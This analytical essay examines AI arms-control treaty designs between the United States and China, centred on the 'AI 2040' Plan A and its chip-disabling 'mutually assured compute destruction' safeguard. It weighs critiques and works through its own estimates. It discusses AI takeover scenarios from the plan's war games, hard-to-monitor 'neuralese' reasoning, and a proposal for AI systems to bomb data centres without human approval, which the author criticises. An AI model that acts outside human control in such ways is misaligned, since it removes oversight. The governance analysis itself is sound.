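The best evidence probably comes from comparing missile defences with MIRVs. The same leaders negotiated over both at the same time, and they limited missile defences, where the two countries were nearly level, but not MIRVs, where the United States was ahead. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Congress disliked missile defences and had already paid for MIRVs, so Nixon might have made the same choices if the countries had been equal in both.

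### Where AI differs

The limits that governments mostly kept without on-site inspectors covered large objects that the other side could count. Chips are like battleships in this respect, but models are not, because they are easy to copy. Progress would also make a fixed limit on AI obsolete much sooner than one on warships. The naval treaty required the parties to meet after eight years to consider new technology. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a limit on training compute would by then permit about 6,600 times as much effective compute as it did at the start (author's own calculation).

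Governments also owned the weapons they were limiting. Private shipyards built many of the battleships, but their main customers were navies, and Hughes could offer to scrap half-finished ships because Washington was paying for them. American AI companies own their models, sell them to the public and answer to investors. A limit would reduce their income, and the government would have to compensate them or let them bear the loss. Even in the 1920s, American shipbuilders, who had much less at stake, paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against the Geneva conference of 1927. The public found out because he sued them for more money. However, the heads of several AI companies asked for a slower race in 2026, which no battleship builder is known to have done.

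The most important difference from AI may be that a lead in warheads did not help a country build the next ones faster. The next bomb took as much uranium and as many engineers whether a country had 100 bombs or 1,000. A follower that spent enough could therefore expect to catch up, as the Soviet Union did twice. A lead in AI could keep growing, because the leader's models help build their successors. A follower that accepted a lower ceiling, as Japan did in 1922, might be unable to catch up if it left the agreement a few years later. Nixon and Kissinger were confident that their lead would last, but a leader in AI that refused a limit might have better grounds for expecting this.

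## Treaty terms meant to keep the leader in

A treaty has to give the leader a reason to sign and a reason to stay, and these aims can conflict. A term that makes leaving ruinous will probably keep the leader in once it has signed, but may also deter it from signing. Proposals for an AI agreement mostly rely on five kinds of term: freezing the lead, sharing the benefits, promising not to sabotage each other, limiting oneself first, and giving each side the power to disable the other's computers.

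### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) combines several of these terms in Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, explained the plan at length in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

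Plan A is meant to prevent a runaway advance through recursive self-improvement. In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029, about a year before recursive self-improvement would have produced superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that both can audit. The group expects the governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the plan. That is optimistic, given how few chips Epoch AI has matched to particular buildings, though governments could demand records that Epoch can't see. The group estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to achieve a runaway advance.

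Training stops for about six months while inspectors install their equipment. It then resumes in data centres that publish their training methods and experiment logs, but not the finished models. Data centres that only serve customers stay private, and slow connections between their chips make training there very inefficient. Kokotajlo prefers publication to periodic audits because a company could do forbidden work for a month between visits, whereas rival companies and foreign governments could read the logs as they appeared.

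The two governments each regulate their own companies and together raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones.

The world's stock of chips keeps growing while the deal is in force, so a collapse would restart the race with much more computing power. The plan's safeguard is *mutually assured compute destruction*, or MACD. New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips depend on the United States in the same way. In case someone finds a way around the codes, American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, in roughly the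 same proportions as before the deal.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) reports that the group estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Friedman adds that, by the group's own assessment, developers had not started some of the core work on verification or were behind on it.

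### Freezing the lead

A treaty could fix the ratio between the two countries' computing power, as the naval treaty of 1922 did for battleships. The leader could then slow down without fear that its rival would overtake it. But the leader would give up the chance to widen its lead and gain a decisive advantage.

In the earlier illustration, a leader that faced a 50 percent threat of sabotage if it raced would sign only if it estimated the risk after signing at 17 percent or less. If the agreement froze its lead, raising the agreement's value to the leader from 70 to 80, it would accept a risk of up to 29 percent. If the agreement instead closed the gap, lowering that value to 62, it would accept no more than 4 percent (author's own calculation).

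Plan A closes much of the gap between the United States and China. In its scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's AI compute by 2040, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique from a research organisation sympathetic to the plan. The cold-storage reserves, which reflect the balance before the deal, are split 80 percent to the United States, 8 percent to China and 12 percent to everyone else. The United States keeps its lead in compute throughout, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, but that lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Any American lead in methods largely disappears because developers have to publish theirs.

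Forethought worries that if the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the new race, and its manufacturing advantage might make it dominant. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would likely lead to a single global dictatorship, but it still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

Beijing could object just as strongly to a frozen lead. Friedman argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to China like containment enforced by technology. Like Japan in 1922, China would probably want something in return. IFP, an American think tank, wants to go further than a freeze and recommends extending the US lead as well as building a fully verifiable data centre.

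Even an agreed ratio of chips might not keep the balance of power stable. Astral Codex Ten points out that if AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. In Plan A, governments therefore also limit economic growth to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute. If Plan A is right to expect AI to make such growth possible, freezing a lead would require the two governments to control far more than their AI laboratories.

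### Sharing the benefits

Sharing mainly changes the follower's incentives. A rival that already has access to the best models gains less by stealing them, has less reason to fear their owner, and would lose that access if it broke the agreement. In Plan A, AI companies around the world can use the published methods, and other countries also get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI produces.

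The leader gives up secrets and some of its customers, but Kokotajlo offers American officials three reasons to think the exchange is worthwhile. A slower race makes them less likely to lose control of AI, makes it harder for a president or chief executive to use superintelligence to take power at home, and gives frightened rivals less reason to start a war. An official who doesn't believe the first reason could still accept the second or third.

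Friedman is not convinced that common dangers are enough to produce an agreement. The United States and China would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who gets access to the research and how to divide the gains. Plan A offers China algorithms and time to catch up, concessions that he thinks Washington is especially unlikely to accept. He also doubts that Chinese leaders would want the offer, because they might prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI that exposed sensitive research and limited their military.

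If the rival cheats, the leader can withdraw access to a model, end payments or reimpose export controls, but it can't take back a published training method. Friedman suggests starting with reversible concessions, such as conditional relief from export controls. A nervous leader would find these easier to offer than publishing all its research, and they would give the rival a continuing reason to comply.

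### A pledge against sabotage

Michael Mazarr's proposal for a mutual promise not to attack AI programmes most directly addresses the leader's fear of attack. A threat of sabotage needs to be paired with this kind of assurance. The leader would give up little beyond its freedom to sabotage the rival.

That freedom has some supporters. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), Kokotajlo describes Plan B, an alternative to his own plan in which the United States slows down a little and holds China back by force. The mildest version is very strict export controls, and the harsher ones involve cyber sabotage or military strikes. A pledge would rule out the harsher versions. Beijing might ask that the pledge also cover export controls, since they serve the same purpose.

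The promise is weak on its own because covert sabotage is hard to trace. A data centre might fail because of a foreign attack, an employee's mistake or a faulty cooling system, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could blame whichever cause suited it. The promise would be more useful if it required both states to remove any hidden access to each other's networks and to investigate suspicious failures together. But a joint investigation would show the suspected attacker how well the damaged site was defended.

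The two governments would also have to decide how to respond to cheating. MIRI's draft agreement allows sabotage against a state that breaks the rules, so a state would be safe from attack only while others believed it was complying. An unconditional pledge not to attack would protect the leader better, but it would leave its rival with fewer ways to enforce the limits. A reasonable compromise might forbid attacks as long as inspectors confirm compliance, and require a waiting period between an accusation and any attack. The waiting period would have to be shorter than the breakout time, which is one reason the other terms matter.

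### Limiting oneself first

Kokotajlo now thinks his team put the steps in the wrong order. In the scenario, the United States does little to restrain its own companies until it has a deal with China. After criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others, he would have the United States regulate its companies first and then ask China to do the same. He argues that a government that has already made sacrifices at home will have more credibility in negotiations, and that many Americans want regulation whatever China does.

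As an example, he tentatively suggests that American AI companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half. He thinks this split would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent and would be fairly easy to check.

Wagman raises the objection that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. Otherwise, the leader gives away its lead. Kokotajlo replies that China's progress depends heavily on American progress, because Chinese developers copy published ideas, train their models on the outputs of American ones and probably benefit from espionage. Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

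Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, both countries have been progressing at the same speed, and American companies then halve their pace. If Chinese companies don't slow down, they catch up in a year. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American work, the Chinese pace falls by a quarter and catching up takes two years (author's own calculation). Kokotajlo gives no measurement of how much Chinese companies copy, so the United States would rely on an uncertain estimate. But it would have time to see whether China responded, and it could speed up again if China didn't.

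To match the limit convincingly, Beijing would have to know where its own chips are. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for them even if it wanted a deal. American officials would then have to decide whether the missing chips were in a secret project or China had lost track of them. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

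Under this term, a leader that fears sabotage can slow down without admitting foreign inspectors, moving its data centres or giving anyone a switch to turn them off. Its power grows more slowly, so its rival has less reason to attack. The leader loses some of its lead but is no easier to attack than before.

### Holding compute hostage

MACD is meant to punish a state that signs and then races. Kokotajlo describes it as a safeguard in case the deal fails, and says the rest of Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk. He also thinks it would be less likely to cause a world war than missile strikes on data centres near Washington or Beijing. A government could switch off chips abroad, or seize the buildings that house them, without killing many people.

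Forethought calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". In the scenario, compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the scenario's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway advance about five times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it 25 times as fast. Kokotajlo's guess on Lawfare's podcast was lower, at about three times as fast for ten times as much compute and ten times as fast for a hundred times as much. The table applies both estimates to an advance that would have taken a year without the deal. The durations, and the last entry for Kokotajlo's guess, are this report's calculations.

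| If the deal fails in | Compute compared with the start | With the estimate Forethought uses | With Kokotajlo's lower guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times as fast, about 15 days | 10 times as fast, about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 600 times as fast, about 15 hours | 100 times as fast, about 4 days |

Depending on the estimate, inspectors and governments would have only two to five weeks by 2033 to detect the breach and stop it. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, even though the company was cooperating. A cheater could also start with any methods that regulators had banned as too dangerous, because Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms before regulators decide whether anyone may use them.

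How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought notes that if a runaway advance would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, speeding it up adds little harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the advance, the plan could create a new danger.

Forethought sees three weaknesses in MACD. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the advance could be over. The violator might also delay the destruction, for example by secretly disabling the switches or flying in troops to defend its data centres. Even if the data centres were destroyed, the violator might already have copied its new models and methods elsewhere.

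MACD works only if the betrayed state is willing to press the switch and lose its own compute. Its most serious weakness is that the state might refuse. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. If the same logic applied to data centres, China would not act against a cheating United States, because destroying American compute would mean losing its own.

The loss would also grow each year. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the victim would have to destroy the cheat's chip factories too, and eventually the robots that could build new ones. Retaliation would cause the same damage to the victim. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

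Suppose the victim expects a loss of L if the cheat's advance ends in disaster or domination. Let p be the chance of that outcome, q the chance that destroying the cheat's compute prevents it, and E the damage to the victim's own economy. The victim presses the switch only if

p × q × L > E

If q is 80 percent and E is a tenth of L, the victim must believe p is above 12.5 percent. If its economy has come to depend so heavily on AI that E is half of L, the threshold rises to 62.5 percent (author's calculation). The threat is therefore least credible in the later years of the plan, when the danger is greatest.

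The threat to destroy new data centres is also weaker against the United States than against China. Before any destruction, China has more than half as much compute as the United States. If both sides' new data centres are destroyed, only the cold-storage reserves remain, and China has a tenth as much compute as the United States. China would therefore worsen its own position in the race that follows if it punished the United States for cheating.

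Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and considers that useful. He doesn't want governments to destroy each other's data centres over a tariff, so the switch has to be too costly to use against anything but an extreme threat, and governments would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. If a new American president restarted the race and other countries weren't frightened enough to respond, he thinks their lack of fear would probably be due to real progress on safety research. The world would also have gained several years to understand the danger.

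That answer assumes that fear roughly follows the actual danger. In his group's war games on Plan A, it sometimes didn't. Players in one game limited computing power without making research public, and after a few years they had learned little about safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls that about two of roughly ten games went this way. The public logs in the full plan might have helped, but a well-informed government can still decide that its economy matters more than the risk.

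Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a software fault could start the destruction. It would also contradict the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it. It would be strange for a treaty meant to keep AI under human control to depend on AI systems that could destroy much of the economy on their own.

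### Who decides what counts as a breach

Before a government puts its data centres at its rival's mercy, it will want to know how the two would settle a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that Plan A has no procedure for this. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 a promising way for models to keep learning after release, which alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

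The essay argues that countries normally sign agreements to narrow the range of such contests. It also doubts that the missing procedure for settling disputes would be easy to add. If the United States and China have equal votes, neither can settle a dispute. If others get a deciding vote, each will fear being outvoted, and a rule that reassures one will tend to put off the other.

A member of the team behind the plan replies in the discussion below the essay. The team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but it thinks open research and MACD would improve on the present even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The essayist answers that this reply compares a vague danger with a definite one. A leader who signs knows that a rival can now cripple the leader's economy. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety, perhaps because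 its own economy depends less on chips or because an unstable president is in office.

Governments would also have no signal of a runaway advance as clear as missiles on radar. They would have to rely on the opinions of experts who often disagree, so they could punish a leader for something it hadn't done. Friedman adds that data centres are valuable and easy to destroy, unlike nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, so a government that feared losing its own might destroy its rival's first.

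More players would make this even harder. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, it would presumably have some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States would then have to rely on China to stop a European breach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

The essay also questions whether China would want such a deal. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months, and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising country may see no need to accept intrusive terms. The essay responds that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China catches up, it will be less interested in one, though the United States may become more interested. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is somewhat more likely than China to refuse, because being ahead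 will make its leaders think they should carry on.

The reply is plausible, but it means that if the lead changes hands, the new leader becomes the reluctant one. The best chance for a deal may come when neither government is confident of winning. That would also be a dangerous time, because in Roussel and colleagues' model, two states are most likely to keep racing when they are close.

### Halting hardware instead

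Forethought proposes reversing the plan's main choice. Governments would ban new AI data centres and chip factories but let software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, the race would resume with about as many chips as when it stopped, and any party that cheated would need a long time to build more. MACD would therefore be much less necessary.

The drawback is that AI improved through better software may be harder to control than AI improved through more hardware. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, but those with less would be tempted to use more efficient designs that reason in strings of numbers people can't read, an approach researchers call *neuralese*. Forethought thinks developers will have to learn to control such systems eventually, but would rather not depend on them early.

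Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and thinks the concerns behind it are real. He prefers hardware partly because governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute also makes it easier to build AI safely. If the safest way to build a system needs ten times the computing power, a world with a growing supply can provide it within a year or two.

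A secret project would be more dangerous under Forethought's plan than under Plan A. If a government hid 1.5 percent of the world's chips in 2030 and added none, its share would fall to about 0.015 percent by 2033 under Plan A, because the open data centres would have grown a hundredfold. Under a hardware freeze, its share would stay at 1.5 percent, and better methods could leak to the project. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues use, three years of normal progress would make the hidden chips 27 times as useful (author's own calculation). Slower software progress would reduce that figure. Forethought also suggests favouring methods that work well only on very large or specialised systems, which a small secret project couldn't use.

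Forethought's best argument for starting with software is that governments could change course more easily. If they found that they couldn't control the new systems, they could still build more data centres. Governments that started with hardware and then found that they couldn't detect cheating or destroy compute quickly would have to demolish factories and data centres that their economies depend on. The argument is a good one because nobody yet knows whether MACD would work.

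In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader favours a similar version, with tight limits on compute and slower progress in algorithms, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another asks what would happen, under stricter secrecy, if both governments learned of an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on a few hidden chips. Each could then use it without the other knowing. This is a serious problem for any plan that lets methods keep improving, including Forethought's.

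A hardware freeze would roughly preserve the ten-to-one lead in compute that the United States held over China before the deal, an attraction for Washington that Forethought doesn't stress. American companies would lose years of planned growth, and chipmakers would lose much of their business, but China wouldn't catch up in chips. Beijing would see the same ratio as a reason to refuse, unless it received something else.

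### Which terms answer the fear of sabotage

| Term | Incentive it changes | What it costs the leader | Effect on the leader's fear of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the lead | The leader can slow down without being overtaken | The chance to pull further ahead | Reduces it if the rival accepts the ratio, since the leader is no longer growing stronger |
| Sharing benefits | The rival has something to lose by attacking or cheating | Customers, and its lead in methods if it publishes them | Reduces it, though slowly |
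| Pledge against sabotage | Attacking a state that complies becomes a breach | Its own freedom to sabotage | Reduces it only if both sides can trace an attack |
| Limiting oneself first | The rival has less to fear and more reason to negotiate | Part of its lead | Reduces it a little and creates no new exposure |
| Hostage compute | Cheating after signing becomes more costly | Control over its new data centres | Increases it |

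MACD is the only one of the five terms that clearly makes the leader easier to cripple, and it does so by design. It might still keep a leader in the agreement. With the values used earlier, if the switches would stop a cheat 90 percent of the time, breaking the agreement is worth 28 to the leader, so it stays unless it puts the risk of unprovoked sabotage above 70 percent. But before it signs, it has given nobody any switches, so it will still join only if it puts that risk at 17 percent or less. The switches can keep a leader in once it has joined, but they give it no reason to join and may well deter it.

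Whether the switches keep the leader in the agreement also depends on the rival's willingness to use them. If they work 90 percent of the time but the rival would use them in only one case out of three, the chance of stopping a cheat falls to 30 percent. Breaking the agreement is then worth 76, and the leader leaves even if it has no fear of sabotage (author's own calculation). The leader would have accepted the exposure without either side getting reliable protection.

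The cold-storage reserves reduce this problem somewhat. If China destroyed the new American data centres without cause and the United States responded in kind, the United States would still have its old ten-to-one lead in compute. But it would have lost a large part of its economy, and China would still know the methods the United States had published, so an American president might find little comfort in the relative lead.

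The arrangement would be easier to accept if each government controlled switches only for the largest training centres, and not for the data centres that hospitals, banks and factories rely on. A shutdown would then do less harm, which would make the threat more believable and a false alarm less damaging. The exempted chips would need close monitoring, since the AI systems that do research could also run on them.

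The order of the terms probably matters as much as their content. A leader that fears sabotage could begin by slowing its own companies and offering benefits it can withdraw, then exchange a pledge against sabotage for a matching Chinese limit. Friedman's preferred treaty is also gradual. It would begin with narrow obligations and include limited inspections, outside help with disputes and notice before withdrawal. If the two governments used hostages at all, they would do so after settling some disputes without them. The drawback is that building a treaty in stages takes time. If Kokotajlo's group is right that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, the treaty might still be at its first stage by then.
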